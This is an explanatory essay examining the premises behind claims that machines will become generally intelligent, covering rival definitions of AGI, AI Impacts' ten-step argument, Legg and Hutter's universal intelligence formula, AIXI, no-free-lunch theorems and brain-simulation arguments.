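# Arguments that machines will become generally intelligent: their premises and the evidence for them

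## What does it mean to say that machines will become generally intelligent?

Most researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean something like a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though they dispute the definition. Unlike a program that can beat every human player at chess but do nothing else, a general machine could also draft a will, plan a harvest and learn an unfamiliar game. Some people who expect such machines argue from what intelligence is, some from the fact that human brains exist, and some from the measured improvement of AI systems.

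The ambition to build generally intelligent machines dates from the beginnings of AI research in the 1950s, but the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came later. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition of systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) describes how a few researchers rallied to the term during a slump in the field, and how business leaders later took it over. Many people now use it for machines far above the human level. This confuses generality with level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

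Language models have caused most of the current excitement. A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word that might come next. During training, a program takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and expresses the error as a number, called the loss. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process through the collection. Programmers don't write in the rules of grammar. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes the general method as changing a model's parameters until the relation between its inputs and outputs approximates the training data. Developers usually then train the model further on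 worked examples and on tasks whose results a person or a program can score.

### Three kinds of definition

One kind of definition compares what machines do with what people do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines AI as a system "at least as intelligent as an average human", and stipulates that behaviour and dispositions to behave are the only measure of intelligence. A machine can therefore qualify without understanding anything or being conscious.

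AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, likewise describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce roughly everything a human can do, but notes that this definition leaves much open, including cost. A machine that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level if cost is ignored, but it would be too expensive for employers to want. For its surveys of researchers, the project uses "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher standard than Chalmers's average human, because no single person is good at every task.

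A second kind of definition is based on the labour market. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition excludes unpaid abilities and allows humans to remain better at some paid work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a more recent company statement, keeps AGI in the mission but doesn't define it.

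In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rejecting skill itself as the measure. He objected that developers can get a high score on a test of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. For its *ARC-AGI Series*, a set of tests built on his work, ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

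A machine could meet OpenAI's definition of general intelligence and fail Chollet's. Suppose a company spends ten years recording every kind of paid task, with millions of examples of each, and trains a machine on the records. The machine has robot bodies for manual jobs, works without supervision, and does most jobs better than the people who held them. But when it is given the rules of a new card game, which a human trainee could play passably by the evening, it plays at random until the company supplies another million examples. It meets OpenAI's definition because it outperforms people at most paid work, but fails Chollet's because it needs so many examples to learn something new. Whether it meets a behavioural definition depends on whether the list of tasks includes learning an unfamiliar game. Conversely, a machine that learned as fast as a bright ten-year-old, but knew only what a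 ten-year-old knows, would meet ARC Prize's definition and fail OpenAI's, because it would outperform almost nobody at work.

A machine that performs well without learning is more plausible than it looks. Chollet observes that a lookup table, which stores past situations and responds to a new one as it would to the nearest match, could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. But real economies keep producing new tasks, so a machine that could not learn would probably soon lose its lead. In practice, the economic definition may therefore require more learning than its wording suggests.

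The choice of definition also changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, cite a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Definitions also affect whether today's systems count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, assessed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that it held only under a performance-based definition. One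 author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is better taken as an illustration than as a finding about today's systems.

Asking whether one of the definitions is correct is probably a mistake. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, the replacement can be more or less satisfactory for their purpose, but not true or false. Chen adds that in a definition used to compare people with machines, the words must mean the same thing for both. "Memory", for example, fails this test because one can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

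### Four claims in one sentence

"Machines will become generally intelligent" can express at least four claims. The possibility claim is that such a machine could exist. The feasibility claim is that people could build one. The arrival claim is that people will build one, and the timing claim is that they will do so by a stated date. Each claim implies the ones before it but not the ones after it.

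Something can be physically possible without being feasible. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) gives the example of the exact pattern of water in Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes, which is possible because it just occurred, though nobody may ever be able to reproduce it on purpose. Something feasible may also never happen. People could have flown to the Moon in 1980, for example, but didn't. When something will happen is a further question. Chalmers argued in 2010 that there would be human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject every forecast for the 2030s.

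### AI Impacts' ten steps

AI Impacts also sets out the fullest explicit argument that generally intelligent machines will arrive. Its conclusion is about "superhuman" AI, meaning a set of systems that together reach human-level performance on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some. The last column of the table below sorts the steps into empirical ones, which depend on observation, and conceptual ones, which depend on definitions or on reasoning from other steps. AI Impacts does not draw this distinction itself.

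| Step | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible. | Empirical |
| 2 | There is no known reason to think that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. | Empirical |
| 3 | Artificial minds have some intrinsic advantages, such as faster signals and no skull to fit inside. | Empirical |
| 4 | Superhuman AI is very likely physically possible. | Conceptual: inference from 1–3 |
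| 5 | Its physical possibility strongly suggests that people can create it. | Mainly conceptual |
| 6 | Present AI systems have capabilities similar in kind to those of human minds, so modified versions of the same processes could match those minds. | Empirical |
| 7 | Superhuman AI will very likely be feasible to create. | Conceptual: inference from 4–6 |
| 8 | It would be worth a great deal of money. | Mainly conceptual |
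| 9 | There will be large incentives to create it. | Empirical |
| 10 | People will likely create it. | Conceptual: inference from 7 and 9 |

Some of these labels need qualifying. Step 1 is more than a plain observation, because no individual brain can do every task as well as the best human, so a single brain is not an example of what AI Impacts has defined. The step relies instead on the whole population of brains, and counts the cost of a task as the cost of the one person who does it. Step 8 is close to true by definition, because machines that do most human work better or more cheaply are worth at least roughly as much as the labour they replace.

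The argument depends heavily on step 5. AI Impacts says something possible might be out of reach because people may be unable to turn a description of it into a workable specification, or unable to carry the specification out. It says these problems don't appear to apply to superhuman intelligence, but gives no argument for this. A critic could reply that AI researchers have been trying to find that specification since the 1950s. Step 6 helps, though AI Impacts treats it as weak support. AI Impacts was also writing in 2022, so the evidence for that step needs updating.

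AI Impacts considers step 9 relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences might cancel the financial rewards. The summary at the top of the page doesn't fully reflect this uncertainty. AI Impacts describes the creation of superhuman AI as "very likely" there, but as only "likely" in step 10.

### Validity and support

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so a valid argument can still have absurd premises. The ten steps do not form a valid argument, and were hardly meant to, because in them possibility only "suggests" feasibility. One can make the argument valid by adding the missing links as premises, such as "if people can build superhuman AI and have strong incentives to, they will". These links are still open to doubt, but readers can now examine them directly. Chalmers gives this as his reason for formalising speculative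 arguments, since it lets opponents see exactly what they have to deny and what denying it would commit them to.

Evidence or argument supports a premise if it makes the premise more probable, and the support is good if it survives the best objections. Support comes in degrees, and moderate doubts about several premises add up. If a valid argument has four premises, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The conclusion is at least that likely, because it might be true even if a premise is false.

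### Five premises

The ten steps and their assumptions can be reduced to four premises, and claims about the near future usually add a fifth. The names for these premises are this report's own.

- The comparability premise: general intelligence is a property that people and machines can share and that can be compared between them.
- The possibility premise: nothing in physics, logic or the nature of mind prevents a machine from having it.
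- The attainability premise: people can find and afford a way to make such a machine.
- The persistence premise: people will keep trying, and nothing will stop them first.
- The continuation premise: present methods will keep improving until they reach that level.

Steps 1 to 4 support the possibility premise, steps 5 to 7 the attainability premise, and steps 8 and 9 the persistence premise. The comparability premise is not in the list because AI Impacts builds it into the definition of superhuman AI. Chalmers states it explicitly and concedes that people might question it.

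*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that AGI measured against human beings isn't truly general, because human intelligence isn't either. Chollet agrees about human intelligence. People solve puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. When asked for the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet therefore considers general intelligence a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks.

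This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a much weaker one to comparing machines with people. If AGI means matching people on the tasks that people do, we need to compare performance task by task, but we need not assume that a single quantity called intelligence underlies it. Chalmers similarly retreats to specific capacities, such as programming ability, when he restates his argument. Deciding which tasks to include is still awkward.

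The possibility claim needs only the comparability and possibility premises. The feasibility claim also needs the attainability premise, and the arrival claim needs the persistence premise on top of those three. An arrival claim without a date does not need the continuation premise, because machines would still have become generally intelligent if language models stopped improving next year and a quite different method succeeded in 2090. The claim "soon, by present methods" needs both the continuation premise and an estimate of pace, since methods can keep improving and still take a century. A forecast that relied on another route, such as simulating a brain in detail, would need a premise about how fast that route is advancing.

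### Defeaters

Chalmers handles persistence differently. He attaches the words "absent defeaters" to his conclusions, so that he argues only for what will happen if nothing gets in the way. A defeater, in his sense, is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision not to go ahead. (AI Impacts uses the same word in its more usual philosophical sense, for a consideration that undermines an inference.)

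Chalmers's definition of a defeater covers only some of the things that could prevent AI. If it covered all of them, "there will be AI, absent defeaters" would be almost trivially true. A discovery that no affordable method exists, for example, would count against the attainability premise rather than as a defeater, because it would show that people never had the capacity to build AI. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity.

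Disinclination is no longer purely hypothetical. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, and said OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender human control. OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. But the statement also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and its proposed limits are on machines more capable than people. If every developer adopted these limits, they could hold back the more extreme forms of superhuman AI without affecting the arrival of AGI.

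## If intelligence is optimisation, does it follow that machines will have it?

One way of defining intelligence makes the arrival of intelligent machines look almost automatic. Suppose intelligence is the power to steer outcomes towards goals, which computer scientists call optimisation. A route planner steers a driver towards the shortest journey and a chess program steers a game towards checkmate, so both already have a little intelligence, and better programs would have more. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

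1. Intelligence is the power to steer outcomes towards goals.
2. Machines steer outcomes towards goals.
3. So machines can be intelligent, and some already are to a small degree.
4. People can go on increasing this power, and widening the range of goals it serves, until it matches a human being's.
5. So machines can become generally intelligent, and they will.

Steps 1 and 2 imply step 3, but nothing beyond it. Step 4 restates the attainability premise, and the claim that "they will" also needs the persistence premise. The definition could still help if it came with a scale that covered both people and machines. Several researchers have tried to build one.

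### Optimisation in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a unit for optimisation. His measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and a way of counting them. Take the outcome the agent achieved, count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. This gives the chance of doing at least that well by picking at random. The measure is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

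bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A lock with ten switches, each either up or down, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. If exactly one setting opens it, a burglar who opens it has reached the best 1 of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits of optimisation. If two settings open it, the figure is 9 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits.

The number depends on what the burglar wanted. Yudkowsky considers thirty coin flips that give a random-looking string. If some mind wanted exactly that string, it achieved 30 bits of optimisation, but one could credit any coin with any amount by inventing suitable wishes. He answers that we can attribute a goal only if stating the goal, and then the events in the light of it, takes less space than stating the events alone. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands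 heads".

The number also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the owner leaves the lock open half the time anyway, finding it open counts as one bit of optimisation.

The measure also ignores how the agent got its result, which is a bigger problem for the argument. A burglar who tries all 1,024 settings in turn scores the same 10 bits as one who works out the combination from the scratches on the switches. One reader of the post complained that the measure did not refer to the number of trials. Another asked how it differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization",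 and in a post of that title the next day he divided optimisation power by the resources used, or by the optimisation that had already gone into making the system.

These qualifications improve the definition but weaken the argument. Machines obviously optimise, since a ten-line program can open the lock. It is much less obvious that they optimise efficiently across many domains, which is roughly what sceptics of machine intelligence already doubted.

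### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, includes the "many domains" condition in its mathematical definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, an agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, it may be better to guess none or two, and an intelligent player notices the bias and switches. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, test or problem can be described as this kind of exchange between an agent and an environment.

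An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the terms mean the following.

- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter allow anything here, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.
- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sign Σ means adding up over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
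- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, which saves them from having to choose how much to discount later rewards.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which they call the reference machine.
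- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of program.

Suppose only two environments existed, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a complicated one with a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one. Agent Q expects 0.5 and 1. P scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and Q scores 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.094, so P is more intelligent.

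Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

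They average over environments because a more intelligent agent can do worse than a less intelligent one in a single case. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and whoever says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is saying yes every time, but in that round the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to have seen the pattern might say no and survive.

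### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explains how it works. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about which one it is in, and gives the simpler ones more weight, as the formula does. After every observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses that predicted the observation gain weight and those that didn't lose it. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward that each possible plan would bring under each hypothesis, averages these by the current weights, and takes the first step of the best plan. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the best plan includes trying something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to add more reward than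 is lost in getting it.

In the coin game, suppose AIXI had only two hypotheses: that the coins are fair, and that both are trick coins with two heads. If the program for fair coins is three bits shorter, that hypothesis starts with eight times the weight. Guessing one head then has a 44% chance of winning and guessing two has a 33% chance, so AIXI guesses one. Two heads come up. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and trick coins always do, so the odds in favour of fair coins fall from 8:1 to 2:1. Guessing two heads now has a 50% chance of winning and guessing one has a 33% chance, so AIXI switches to two after a single toss.

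The real AIXI does this with infinitely many hypotheses, which no computer can do. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter programs would eventually produce it and which would run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the exact Legg-Hutter score of a chatbot or a person. Programmers can write algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to make steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which did not explain how to build a modern engine.

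AIXI illustrates why a definition can't show that anything satisfies it. The phrase "the largest prime number" is clear, but no such number exists. AIXI does exist as a mathematical function, but no machine can compute it, so its existence doesn't establish the possibility premise, let alone the attainability premise.

Genewein and colleagues try to connect the ideal to present methods. They argue that a language model that learns to predict vast and varied text is a rough, practical version of AIXI's predictor, and that adding planning would give something like the full AIXI agent. This might explain why present methods have gone as far as they have. But they call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

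### From one goal to many

Legg and Hutter themselves point out that success at one task proves little. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its programmers modified it. Deep Blue would score very low on their formula, because chess is only one of the infinitely many environments the formula covers.

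More computing power doesn't close this gap by itself, because brute-force optimisation depends on being able to check candidate answers quickly. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) made this objection to o3, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones. It had done well on Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle comes with worked examples, so a system can try huge numbers of candidate rules and keep one that fits. A government can't test thousands of pension policies this way before choosing one. Pfister and Jud conclude that trying huge numbers of ready-made operations cannot be a basis for AGI. That seems right about trial and error alone, though a system that had learned which candidates were worth trying would need far fewer trials.

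### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the shortest programs in each can differ in length by at most a constant number of bits. Theorists often ignore this constant, because with enough data it stops mattering. But in Legg and Hutter's formula it appears in an exponent, where a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

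With a different reference machine, the program lengths could be swapped, so that the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 3. Agent P would then score 0.9/32 + 0.2/8, or about 0.053, and agent Q would score 0.5/32 + 1/8, or about 0.141. Q would now be the more intelligent, though neither agent has changed.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* (2015) that this problem arises for any computable policy, however stupid, such as always pressing the left-hand button. They constructed a reference machine on which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward for ever. On that machine, an agent that always presses left comes close to the maximum score. If AIXI, which Hutter himself invented, starts with the machine's weights and gets some reward from pressing left, it will keep pressing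 left. It is nearly certain that anything else would be a disaster, so it never finds out otherwise.

Bennett concludes that intelligence can't be a property of software alone, because the same program may go from success to failure when it is put in a different robot body or its results are judged by a different standard. Another option is to keep the formula but stop claiming that it is absolute. A score relative to a reference machine that we find natural is still informative, as a price in dollars is, but people then have to decide which machine is natural. In practice, this means arguing about which tasks matter, and the rival definitions of AGI already differ on that.

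### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems challenge the idea of general intelligence more directly. Four closed boxes each contain a white or a black ball. You open two and find white in both. The other two boxes could hold any of four combinations. The table shows how many of the two remaining balls three different predictors get right.

| Last two boxes | Predicts white, white | Predicts black, black | Predicts white, black |
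|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| White, black | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Black, white | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black, black | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four possibilities count equally, every predictor averages one right guess out of two. Opening the third box before guessing the fourth doesn't help, because the fourth is white in one of the two remaining possibilities and black in the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by the same kind of counting. With *k* possible answers per case, any predictor is right on an unseen case in exactly 1/*k* of the possible worlds that fit the data. If intelligence means doing well across all possible problems, and all of them count equally, then nothing is more intelligent than anything else.

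Pfister and Jud reply that an agent doesn't have to do well on all possible problems. Intelligence is useful only in worlds with some regularity, because pure noise contains nothing to learn. An agent can beat the average in regular worlds, but it will then do worse in irregular ones. They add that when designers assume more regularities, the agent is more efficient if those assumptions are true, but there is a greater risk that the assumptions are false.

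Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience can't ultimately justify our expectations about which regularities will hold, because learning how to learn is itself a prediction problem, and the same counting applies to it. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed answer to each of nineteen possible inputs. A creature survives the day if its answer equals that day's input. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor gets those three right. If the population began with every possible creature in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen lives through the fourth day when the input is new, because selection on the first three inputs has no effect on how the survivors answer a new one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that evolution works because natural processes produce simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so real populations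 don't begin with every possible creature in equal numbers.

Their own answer is a version of universal induction, the prediction method used in AIXI. The learner treats every possible program as a predictor, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts with the weighted average. The average can never do much worse than any one of the programs. For example, a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the average's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 100 bits, however long the data. Over a million predictions, the excess averages at most about 0.0001 bits per prediction.

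The 2026 paper adds that the programs may consult everything the learner already has access to, such as a library or a snapshot of the internet. A program then counts as "simple" if it is easy to reach from what the learner already has. The paper proves that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can beat this one only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. For example, a program containing next year's football results would predict them better, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

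In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. This is a good objection to Legg and Hutter's weights, at least as a guide to the world we live in. It is a weaker objection to Ebtekar and colleagues, who admit that their method may predict badly and claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. But that guarantee assumes unlimited computing time, and their method, like AIXI, is impossible to compute. They cite some evidence that neural networks also favour simple solutions, but leave open whether this extends to short programs in general.

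The foundations of induction matter less to the argument about machines than they might seem to, because the counting in the theorems applies to brains as much as to computers. People predict well because they have the right expectations about the world, wherever they got them, and the theorems give no reason why a machine couldn't have the same expectations.

### Is there one thing to compare?

The comparability premise says that people and machines can share general intelligence and that we can compare how much of it they have. Legg and Hutter's formula meets the first half by treating a person as another agent. But it is unclear which machine we should compare with which person. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues say we should compare it with a network's design and training method rather than with the finished model. It is similarly unclear whether the person should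 be a newborn, who can do very little, or an adult, who has had decades of training.

Chollet's measure is meant to address this. For each task, it takes the skill a system reaches, gives more credit the further the task is from anything the system has met, and divides by the knowledge the system started with plus the experience it needed. It then averages over a chosen range of tasks. Bennett points out that this measure descends from Legg and Hutter's and also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The main difference is that Chollet divides by prior knowledge and experience. Suppose programmers build perfect play at a thousand simple games into a machine. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it full credit for every game, while Chollet's would lower its score because the knowledge was built in.

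Chollet's definition is probably closer to what people mean when they call a child bright. But it is hard to measure the knowledge a system started with. Evolution gave human babies a great deal, and nobody knows how many bits it amounts to. Chollet gets round this by designing puzzles that use only basic notions, such as objects and counting, that he expects every test-taker to have.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, said that it is highly specialised and only seems general because we can't imagine the problems we are blind to. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that a brain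 can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they differed largely over vocabulary, and that what a system can learn efficiently matters as well as what it could learn in theory.

LeCun and Hassabis were each partly right. There are 2^1,024 ways of labelling the settings of the ten-switch lock "open" or "shut", and a person could learn almost none of them without memorising the whole list. By that count, humans are highly specialised. But nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, and no machine could do better with them, so LeCun's point doesn't show that machines are at a disadvantage. Hassabis's "in principle" is also weaker than it sounds, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could run any learning program too. To compare people with machines, we have to look at what each can learn with the resources it has,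 on tasks that somebody cares about.

Another approach is to look for a common quantity in the data. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, usually called *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, relies on a similar pattern.

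This evidence is limited. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, which alone could raise all their scores together. Measures can rise together without reflecting a single general ability, as top speed, acceleration and price do among cars. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on their factor, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Even a genuine general factor among models wouldn't put models and people on a single scale, since test scores might correlate differently in the two groups.

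Chalmers makes the argument without such a scale. He replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, such as the ability to program, which he calls G. He chooses one that makes systems better at creating other systems with even more of it. He then assumes only that other capacities we care about, such as planning or scientific reasoning, tend to increase with G. If they do, people who raise G will tend to raise those capacities too, whether or not any of them counts as intelligence.

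This is an improvement because it replaces a dispute about a word with a question that evidence could settle. But the argument now has the correlation as a premise, and correlations that hold among people can fail among machines. A person who could multiply twenty-digit numbers in a second would probably be good at other mathematics, but a calculator isn't. The factor studies give some support for the correlation within one family of machines. It is less clear whether machines that program well will also be persuasive or have practical judgement.

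Bennett's standard ranks systems without relying on any correlation. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and some more. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it can't rank a language model that translates Finnish against a six-year-old who ties a shoelace, because each can do something the other can't.

### How far the definition goes

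The comparability premise thus survives in its modest, task-by-task form. Defining intelligence as optimisation also gives the possibility premise some support, though of a peculiar kind. A table could list the action AIXI would take after every possible history up to some length. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so a longer table leaves less reward to be won after it runs out. A long enough table therefore scores as close to AIXI as you like. A machine can look things up in a table, so for any person who scores below the maximum, a higher-scoring machine is conceivable.

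With ten possible perceptions at each step, a table covering only a hundred steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No one has a way to fill in the table either, because AIXI is impossible to compute. So there is no logical obstacle to a machine that outperforms people if its size is unlimited. Whether a machine of practical size could do so is a question about physics and engineering, which no definition of intelligence can answer.

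## Could a machine match human intelligence in principle?

The best-known argument that a machine of finite size could match human intelligence comes from physics, and has three steps.

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So a computer can simulate the human brain.

This argument establishes the possibility premise only if a simulated brain would also be intelligent, which Chalmers makes a separate premise in his version. He supports the first step by pointing out that every organ, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The assumption that a simulated brain would be intelligent is harder to defend, and people often defend it with the wrong principle.

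### What a clerk can calculate

The wrong principle is the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the 1930s. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations for a living, and the thesis is about what such a person can work out by an "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method. It must have a finite number of exact instructions, reach the result in a finite number of steps, be something a person could carry out with only pencil and paper, and require no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets these conditions, unlike deciding which of two witnesses is lying.

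A Turing machine is an imaginary device that calculates by following a finite table of rules. It moves along a tape divided into squares and reads the symbol on each one, and the rules determine what it writes and where it goes next. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by an effective method. Logicians generally accept it, partly because every attempt to define effective calculation exactly has picked out the same set of functions.

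The Church-Turing thesis says only that a Turing machine can do anything a clerk could do by rote, so it implies nothing about brains. Suppose a machine took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would get through infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could therefore run any given program and find out whether it ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Physics may well rule out such a machine, but the thesis doesn't, because no clerk could work like that. If neurons somehow worked that way, the thesis would still be true, but a Turing machine would be unable to simulate a brain.

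Even the philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of AI, relied on the Church–Turing thesis in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* when he said that a computer could obviously simulate the brain's operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support claims about simulating physical systems. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini 2007) similarly concludes that the thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain our mental capacities.

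### Deutsch's principle

Step 2 needs a principle about physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". He counted a simulation as perfect if some program could make the computer's outputs indistinguishable from the original system's in any experiment.

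A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics. The angle of a pendulum, for example, might be a number whose decimals never end or repeat, while the machine's input has to be finite. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of distinguishable states. He also gave a reason to think that real systems have only finitely many such states. If the theory of black holes is right, a region with surface area *A* has at most e^(*Ac*³/4*ħG*) distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *G* is the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, which is big enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 1.2 × 10⁶⁸. Recording which of these states the sphere was in would take about 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits. The principle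 requires only that this number be finite, however large it is.

The argument requires much less than a perfect simulation of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the weaker principle that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Even that is probably more than the argument needs. People remain intelligent after a cup of coffee or a bad night's sleep, so intelligence can't depend on the exact position of every molecule. If a simulation of your brain gradually drifted away from what you would have said, it might still say something equally sensible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that a machine only has to fall within the range of human intelligence.

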